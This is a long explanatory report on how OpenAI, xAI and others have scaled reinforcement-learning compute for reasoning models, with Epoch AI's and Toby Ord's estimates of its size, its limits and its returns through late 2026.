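# RL compute scaling at OpenAI and xAI, and Epoch AI's analyses of its limits

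## What is RL compute, and what have OpenAI and xAI said about theirs?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses for this training. Researchers earlier used RL to build programs that mastered chess and Go. Since 2024, AI companies have also used it to teach language models to work through hard problems in mathematics, science and programming step by step.

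Two companies have said that they raised their RL compute about tenfold from one model to the next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said this about its o3 model in April 2025. Three months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now a part of SpaceX, announced that RL for its Grok 4 model had reached the scale of pre-training, the earlier stage that used to take nearly all the compute. Neither company gave an absolute figure. The research group Epoch AI, which studies the inputs to AI progress, has tried to estimate from these statements how large RL training was and how long it could keep growing at that pace. The answer depends heavily on the starting size, because only a small RL run can grow tenfold several times before it needs a company's whole supply of chips.

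### One step of RL

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Because the text already exists, the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. RL comes after pre-training and requires the model to generate its own training material.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) describe how RL training works under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model receives a task, such as a competition maths problem, and writes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts or episodes. A developer may ask for anything from a few to hundreds per task. A grader then scores each rollout. It can compare a maths answer with a known one, or run tests on code. Where no single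 answer is right, a second language model can mark the attempt against a rubric. The training program then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the better rollouts more likely.

"Better" here means better than the rest of the group. GRPO takes a rollout's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a weight of +1.73 in the update and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute used to generate them. This is one reason developers work hard to find problems of medium difficulty.

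The usual unit for all this is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. Training runs use enormous numbers of them: by mid-2025 the largest had passed 10^26. For RL, a rough account of the total is

RL compute ≈ tasks × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout × FLOP per token.

Patel and AJ call RL "inference heavy" (inference is running a model to produce output). Most of the chip time in RL does tend to go to generating tokens, but generation doesn't necessarily account for most of the FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (model weight) and training on it takes about 6, so an update that uses every rollout can take more FLOP than generating the rollouts did. Generation is slow because a model produces one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory, running far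 below their peak speed. Grader models also generate tokens, and rollouts that use tools have to wait for the tools to respond. RL's share of a company's compute can therefore look quite different in chip-hours and in FLOP.

Companies usually plot results against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. A straight rising line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so progress that looks steady requires ten times as much compute at each step.

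### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI published its first chart of this kind on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. The chart, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), has two panels showing o1's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. AIME is a 15-problem exam that helps select the US mathematics olympiad team. The left panel plots accuracy against the compute used in RL training, and the right panel plots it against the compute used for thinking at test time. Accuracy climbs smoothly in both. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so the chart shows that more compute helped but not how much compute each dot represents.

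The accompanying text gave more detail about results than about inputs. The finished o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exam with a single attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling RL differ substantially from those on pre-training and that it was still investigating them, but it did not say what they were.

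When OpenAI previewed o3 that December, its researcher Nat McAleese attributed the model's lead over o1 to a larger scale of RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. He did not say how much larger. OpenAI gave a figure at the full release on 16 April 2025, in a chart shown briefly during the launch livestream. The chart again plots AIME accuracy against training compute, this time for both models, and shows the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not say what the compute axis measured.

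Epoch AI thinks, with good reason, that the axis almost certainly counts only RL compute. The earliest o1 point on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on AIME. If the axis counted all training, including pre-training, that model would have been trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute, which would hardly be enough for olympiad-level maths. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 models, stopping pre-training at a different stage for each, which makes little sense as an experiment. If the axis counts only RL, the points are snapshots of one fully pre-trained model during its RL training.

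Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Suppose pre-training took 100 units of compute and o1's RL took 1. Using ten times as much RL compute for o3 would raise the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%, so the two models would nearly overlap on a logarithmic axis of total compute. Ten times the RL compute therefore doesn't mean ten times the total training compute.

In its launch post for o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had retraced the scaling path of its earlier GPT models, "this time in RL", and had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" while still seeing clear gains. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which fits the chart. A model that thinks for longer when people use it will normally have written longer rollouts in training too, so some of the tenfold increase in RL compute may have gone into longer attempts rather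 than more of them, but OpenAI did not break the figure down.

A month later, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts discussed the future of RL compute at AI Ascent, an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to a Chinese transcript in Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), his slides showed GPT-4o's compute as all pre-training, o1's with some RL added, and o3's with perhaps a little more. They showed a future model with a large amount of RL compute, and a later one with RL dominating the total. He borrowed an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which likens pre-training to a cake and RL to the cherry on top, and said OpenAI wanted to crush the cake under a giant cherry.

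This was a statement of intent, and Roberts said that the proportions were schematic and only the direction was right. Patel and AJ reprinted his slide in June 2025 to show where the labs wanted to go, and noted that the labs still generally spent little on RL compared with pre-training.

### xAI and Grok 4

On 9 July 2025 xAI announced that it had already reached, or nearly reached, that point. It made the claim in a written post, on a slide and in remarks on the launch livestream, and the three versions are not quite consistent.

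In its written account, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI said it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the chips on which AI models train), to run RL "at pretraining scale". It said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times more compute-efficient, and that a large data-collection effort had extended the checkable training problems from mostly maths and code to many other fields. xAI also reported smooth gains during the run, which used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

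That account leaves much unclear. We can't infer from the cluster's size how long RL ran on it or how many of the chips it used. The sixfold efficiency gain might come on top of the tenfold increase, which would make Grok 4's RL worth some 60 times the earlier run. Or xAI might have already counted the gain in the tenfold figure, in which case the raw increase was less than twofold. The wording favours the first reading, since "training on" more compute most naturally refers to the raw amount. "Pretraining scale" could mean anything from "on the same cluster" to "with the same number of FLOP".

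xAI's livestream slide was more definite than its written post, which does not give a ratio of RL to pre-training compute. The slide showed the two as bars of equal height for Grok 4. If xAI was counting chip-hours, and the chips ran at half the efficiency in RL that they did in pre-training, then RL used half as many FLOP as pre-training. The equal bars may also represent a rough comparison rather than a measured equality.

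Sources differ on what Grok 4's tenfold RL compute is being compared with. Stephanie Palazzolo at The Information, a technology news outlet, reported it as a comparison with Grok 3, xAI's previous model. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the cluster with ten times more RL compute than any rival model. The phrase in the post, "than had been used previously", could mean either, but it directly follows a passage about Grok 3's reasoning version. xAI also knew how much compute it had used for Grok 3, but could not have known how much OpenAI or Google had used, since they don't publish it. The comparison with Grok 3 is therefore more reliable, and Ba's version is at best an informed guess about competitors.

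According to Buntz, Musk also said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so that Grok 4 had 100 times the training of Grok 2. The second increase makes more sense as a figure for RL alone, because as a figure for total training it is hard to reconcile with the slide. If RL and pre-training were equal, Grok 4's total was twice its pre-training. Because Grok 3's own RL was small, a tenfold increase in the total would require pre-training to have grown about fivefold. xAI's post mentions no such increase, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), treats the base models of Grok 3 and Grok 4 as the same size.

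### What the ratios leave out

OpenAI and xAI both gave their RL compute as a multiple of an amount they never stated. A chart without numbers doesn't show whether a tenfold increase started from a small RL run or a large one, so anyone who wants the absolute size has to estimate it from other companies' models.

OpenAI and xAI also did not say how many tasks their models practised on, how many rollouts (attempts) they made of each, or how long a typical rollout was. A developer can increase RL compute tenfold by collecting ten times as many problems, trying each problem ten times as often, or making each attempt ten times as long. Longer attempts avoid the need for a large supply of new problems, but they make each round of learning slower and more expensive. A company that has scaled mainly by lengthening attempts has therefore learnt something quite different about the cost of its next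 tenfold increase than a company that has mainly added problems.

It is also unclear what the companies count as RL compute. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for reasoning models, and that no developer, not even the relatively open ones, has published how much compute its research runs use. A company may need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and scoring methods work, and together these could use far more compute than the run that produced the released model. Some developers also fine-tune a model on worked examples of good reasoning before RL begins, and whether to count that as "reasoning training" is a judgment call.

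Preparing the problems also takes compute. Patel and AJ give the example of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, whose reasoning stage used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. But each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and finding such pairs took a lot of filtering and repeated trial runs. It is unclear whether OpenAI or xAI would count this kind of work as RL compute.

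### After Grok 4

For GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-6.2, OpenAI appears to have published nothing like the o3 chart. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, the newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* listed parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed and called this the company's usual practice. OpenAI confirmed that it still used RL to reward useful reasoning but did not say how much.

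xAI, which took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, has likewise given no RL multiple for its later Grok models that would compare with the one for Grok 4. Its account of Grok 4.6 in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) relates it, put the stress on a longer initial training run with AI-generated data. Fine-tuning and then RL followed, with no amounts attached.

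Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026. The numbers Musk has publicised for it are mostly parameter counts. 凤凰网 reports that in April he said models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters were in training, but did not say which would become Grok 5. In December he also said that a team had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training, RL and inference software from scratch. Faster software could get more RL out of the same chips, but he did not say how much more.

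The most informative recent source inside Musk's group is Cursor, which SpaceX bought in June 2026. Cursor makes a programming tool and trains its own coding models for it. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May, shortly before the purchase, describes the latest of these models. Cursor's engineers started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and put it through further pre-training and a large amount of RL. Single rollouts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. During RL the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the engineers kept selecting and creating harder ones. They used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, but this increase in tasks can't be converted into compute without the number and length of the rollouts.

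A newsletter, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went to Cursor's own post-training and RL. This figure is uncertain because it does not appear in the text of Cursor's announcement. If it is right, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute on the model as the rest of its training had taken, which roughly matches Roberts's last slide. But Cursor started from another company's base model, and the 85% may include further pre-training as well as RL. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, but did not say how much of that would go to RL.

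## How large was RL training, and how long did Epoch AI expect its growth to last?

OpenAI had published a ratio but no amounts of compute, so in May 2025 Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, looked for other reasoning models whose developers had disclosed enough for an estimate. He found three, along with a remark by the head of a rival company. None of this evidence is strong, but he thought it good enough to forecast that developers could raise RL compute further, though probably not by many factors of ten, and that growth of tenfold every few months might end within about a year.

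### The clues to o1 and o3

DeepSeek-R1 was the closest match, since it scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks. Ege Erdil had estimated in Epoch's newsletter that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $1 million and generated some 2 trillion tokens. That is about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The FLOP estimate is consistent with the rule of thumb that RL takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and trained on. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion is 5.9 × 10^23. This checks only the arithmetic, because the token count is itself an estimate.

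Josh You thought o1 was probably a larger model than R1, because it cost much more to run, and a larger model needs more compute for every token of RL. Either company could have trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to save compute, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra matched R1 and o1 on benchmarks with a smaller RL stage. Nvidia disclosed that this stage took 140,000 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour). Josh You assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the Llama model that Nvidia started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less RL compute. Its RL ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem, or about 46,000 attempts in total. If each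 attempt used 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total is 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pre-training compute.

The RL stages of these three models therefore differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000, although all three models scored well. This is partly because Nvidia and Microsoft first fine-tuned their models on worked solutions from R1 and o3-mini respectively, which passed on some of what those reasoning models had learnt through RL. OpenAI had no stronger reasoning model to copy when it trained o1, so Phi-4's tiny RL stage is poor evidence that o1's was small.

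Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions and billions. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training cost about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that price, $1 million buys about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the R1 estimate, and hundreds of millions buy 10^26 or more. But Amodei may have meant his figures only as an illustration, and he would have had to guess at his competitors' spending.

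Josh You of Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less compute for RL than the largest training runs used in total. He doubted that the gap was many factors of ten, since R1 and Nemotron had both passed 10^23 FLOP and o3 could easily have used more.

### When RL catches up

The forecast depends on two growth rates. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1, with ten times the RL compute. The compute of the largest training runs, counting all stages, was growing about fourfold a year. If RL starts at R and the largest runs at F, and RL grows tenfold every m months, RL catches up after t months, when

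R × 10^(t/m) = F × 4^(t/12).

If RL training starts at R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, it would reach the size of the largest training runs in about 11 months. This assumes those runs start at 10^26 FLOP, 167 times as much, and keep growing in the meantime. Other starting sizes and growth rates give the following results.

| RL compute at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
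|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. A developer can still shift compute from pre-training to RL, but if RL already uses half the total, this can at most double RL compute. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four.

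The starting size affects the date less than the pace of growth does. A tenfold error in You's estimate of the starting size moves the date by about five months in the middle column. The estimate of the pace comes from a single pair of releases. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 in September 2024, seven months before o3. At tenfold every seven months, RL that starts from R1's level needs two years to catch up. Release dates are also a poor guide to when OpenAI ran the training.

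The argument puts a limit on the growth of compute, but is much weaker evidence of a limit on capability. Josh You thought progress might slow once RL caught up. He also allowed that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the improvement so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly even as compute grew more slowly. Compute growth could also stall before RL caught up. Developers might run short of suitable problems, or find that training on maths and code helped little with less clearly defined work. They might also have to keep spending so much on experiments that less was left for the final run.

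### Grok 4 as a test

xAI announced that Grok 4's RL had reached the scale of pre-training only two months after You's analysis. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, even the fastest growth in the table's middle row puts that point in September. If xAI's claim is literally true, RL caught up slightly ahead of schedule.

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 don't settle how large its RL training was. Epoch's summary of key findings puts the whole training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its page on Grok 4's environmental footprint estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 200,000 H100s running for about seven weeks, and cost $490 million. The cost is mostly the hours multiplied by a rental price of about $2 each, and Epoch estimated the hours from what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch warns that xAI's statements were often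 vague and that the uncertainty is large.

The estimates are also plausible together only if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 246 million H100-hours at full speed would give 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would have had to average 56% of that peak, well above the 30% to 40% that You gives as usual for large training runs. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast but less precise, they would have had to average a plausible 28% of peak.

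RL's share of the total compute depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch analysis (Denain and Wu, 2026), assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for RL. If xAI gave both stages the same number of chip-hours, RL would have used half as many FLOP as pre-training at the middle of each range. At the extremes, it would have used between a seventh as many and a third more. The paper's appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%, which would put RL well below half of pre-training's FLOP in most cases.

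Outside observers estimated at the time that Grok 4's RL used about a fifth of the FLOP of its pre-training, perhaps 6 × 10^25 against 3 × 10^26. One argument for this ratio is that xAI charged five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Reading a prompt uses a chip in much the same way as pre-training, while writing an answer is closer to RL, so the price gap may reflect the gap in utilisation. Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, the estimate gives a plausible size for Grok 3's RL of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the figure for Grok 4 and ten times the estimate for R1.

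On these numbers, RL had caught up in chip-hours but was still well behind in FLOP. Chip-hours matter more for the convergence argument because the supply of chips limits how far a company can expand RL. RL that uses chips inefficiently reaches that limit at a lower FLOP count than You's calculation implies.

### GPT-5 and the compute outside the final run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until late 2024, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning training then made post-training a much better use of additional compute, and Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

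Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked time. Experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive, good training problems take time to design and collect, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. In Epoch's view, OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

The account is plausible, but its numbers are imprecise. Epoch estimates that GPT-5's RL used 10% to 200% as much compute as its pre-training, so the total could be 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5's compute is nearly as uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as low-precision, while the article on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which would imply several times as much compute.

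Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. RL compute was growing so much faster than pre-training compute that its growth could not last "much more than a year", after which a better model would again need a larger total. GPT-6 would therefore need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that pre-training with 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

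These figures cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu found that such runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The proportion was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest of this spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. So GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run was smaller.

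This also makes You's ceiling less firm than it looks. He compared RL with the largest training runs, but a company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could in principle make one several times larger by cutting experiments. Few companies are likely to cut many experiments, though, because the final run depends on their results.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The easiest forecast to judge is that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. Had it grown tenfold every four months from R1's level in January 2025, it would have reached 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic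 co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes RL. So at Anthropic, RL compute either stopped growing that fast or never did. Some Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest ones probably did.

You's argument explains only part of this. He expected RL to slow down when it reached the limit on total compute, but Anthropic's models were well below the largest known run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish as crediting many of the recent gains to better algorithms, a possibility You had left open. Chips were also not always so scarce by then. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough to provide the chip-hours for Grok 4's whole training run in six days.

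Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which makes Epoch AI's broader forecasts harder to check. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than the fourfold rate that You used. Yet the largest known run in Epoch's summary is still Grok 4, from July 2025. Fivefold growth from there would have produced a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend or companies no longer disclose enough to identify them. You's forecast that no pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027 has held so far, unless such a run went undisclosed. Epoch also extrapolated that there would be around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which looks doubtful if many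 Claude models fall below that threshold.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge the forecast for GPT-6, because OpenAI released the model without disclosing its training compute. The best indirect evidence is the company's record of pre-training loss, which its chief scientist published in November in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record uses log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values are better. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had held out of training.

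*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits a line with one bend to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

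Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. This pattern supports Epoch's account that OpenAI put less pre-training into GPT-5 than into GPT-4.5 and relied on RL to make up the difference.

The steep stretch is harder to interpret. It fits Epoch's forecast that OpenAI would return to scaling pre-training, but better algorithms or data could produce the same fall in loss. The chart plots loss against date, where Raschka would have preferred training FLOP. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed a pre-training effort that had failed to scale for two years, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up with compute it already had. If so, part of the jump is catching up, and the new slope shouldn't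 last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The data can't show whether RL compute kept growing, because OpenAI measured the loss before RL began.

You's more tentative suggestion, that capability might slow down too, has not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, predicted more firmly that progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizable share of compute. Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has instead risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But an industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's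 Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, and that Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from expanding RL to a large scale a year after OpenAI did. If so, some of the progress in 2026 came from Anthropic still making the jump OpenAI had already made.

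## How much improvement does ten times more RL compute buy?

The best-known answer comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who based it on OpenAI's own charts. In October 2025, he argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that extra RL compute improves performance much less than extra inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to think about each question. He also thought that cheap growth in RL was nearly over. Epoch AI replied that the evidence was too limited to support his numbers, and several research teams have since measured RL's returns on models they could study directly.

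### The slope of OpenAI's charts

Ord judged from the spacing on OpenAI's o1 chart that both compute axes cover a hundredfold increase. OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms this. Ord reproduces that version in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. The o3 chart covers a larger increase in RL compute, about 10,000-fold.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy on AIME | Points per tenfold increase |
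|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points for RL and 30 for inference. By his estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100x) or four in RL compute (10,000x). Ten times more RL compute is therefore worth about three times more inference compute.

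Ord's 10,000x is rounded. A straight line gives about 4,300x for the o1 numbers and about 7,400x for the o3 numbers. The straight line is only an approximation, since accuracy can't pass 100%, and Ord assumes that the points lie on the middle of an S-curve. A standard S-curve through the same end points gives about 11,000x for o1 and 4,500x for o3. So Ord's number has the right order of magnitude but is towards the high end of what the charts support.

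Ord checked the threefold rule against other OpenAI charts. o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL compute. This is a fair test, although Epoch AI thinks o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1, a newer base model than o1's, in which case RL doesn't account for all of the improvement. Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. That supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, which OpenAI never said.

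### The price of the next tenfold

If pre-training costs 1 unit, each tenfold increase in RL raises the total as follows.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

On Ord's slope, every row brings the same gain. He uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3: with 9% more training compute, OpenAI got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens on every query. He puts Grok 4 in the third row, based on xAI's slide. Another tenfold increase in RL compute from there would multiply total training compute by 5.5. If Grok 4's RL took only a fifth as many FLOP as its pre-training, as outside observers estimated, the next tenfold increase would multiply total FLOP by 2.5, but chip-hours would still grow by a factor close to Ord's 5.5.

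Ord then estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute. He cites Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with board games and a 2023 Epoch analysis, which both suggest that matching a 100x increase in training compute takes about 1,000x more inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so the 1,000x becomes 1,000,000x. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's 200,000-GPU data centre with five data centres of the same size.

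Only the first link in this chain is documented, and only approximately. The exchange rate between training and inference is a guess when applied to current language models. The last link is a bigger guess because it applies a slope from one maths exam to general capability, over a longer range than OpenAI's charts cover. Ord himself calls the result an educated guess. Small errors matter a great deal because they affect the exponent. If RL needs one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference, the estimate falls from a million to about 30,000. If inference also traded one for one with training, it would fall to 1,000. Even a 1,000-fold increase would take more than four years at the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch reports.

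Ord's near-term forecast is less dramatic, and he has softened it. In October he expected ten times more RL to bring one more jump in reasoning ability, and in the November version he expected "another jump or two" from 10x or 100x. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he wrote that RL compute could probably grow about 10x before it matched pre-training. He thought companies could afford another 10x after that, because GPT-4.5 was already a run of that size. He expected companies to keep scaling RL while balancing the three kinds of compute, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2 for pre-training, RL and inference.

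### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which concedes that more inference often looks more efficient than more RL when a model can solve a task by thinking longer. It also accepts that RL helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. It even suggests that Ord may have underrated inference, since his figures mostly leave out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

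Epoch's first objection is that the slope was read off a few points on a chart with unnumbered axes, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows the details of the training runs. The labelled version of the o1 chart resolves the problem with the axes, at least for ratios, but not the other two problems.

The more important objection is that the slope may have changed. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch thinks better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably made RL more efficient since o3. It cites, for example, an experiment in which the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. An improvement that made every FLOP three times as productive would give a one-off gain by shifting the curve to the left, but the next tenfold increase in compute would add no more than before.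 Epoch's argument therefore depends on recipes that make the curve steeper, or on a steady supply of one-off gains.

Epoch also points out that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not do before, however long they thought. Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to such tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found mixed evidence on this when they gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In maths, RL usually raised the single-attempt score but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, RL training on maths raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. RL seems to expand the range of problems a model can solve mainly where the model starts out weak.

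### Ceiling and speed

Epoch's example comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Interconnects' *How to scale RL* called the first definitive paper on the subject. The team, mostly at Meta, wanted to predict from the early part of an RL run how good the model would eventually become. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised on about 53,000 maths problems. Every 100 training steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each, and they fitted the results with an S-curve:

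R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on where on the curve it starts. With B at 2, about what the team measured for their full recipe, a tenfold increase centred on C_mid takes the model from 9% to 91% of its total gain. The next tenfold increase brings nearly all the rest, and further compute adds almost nothing.

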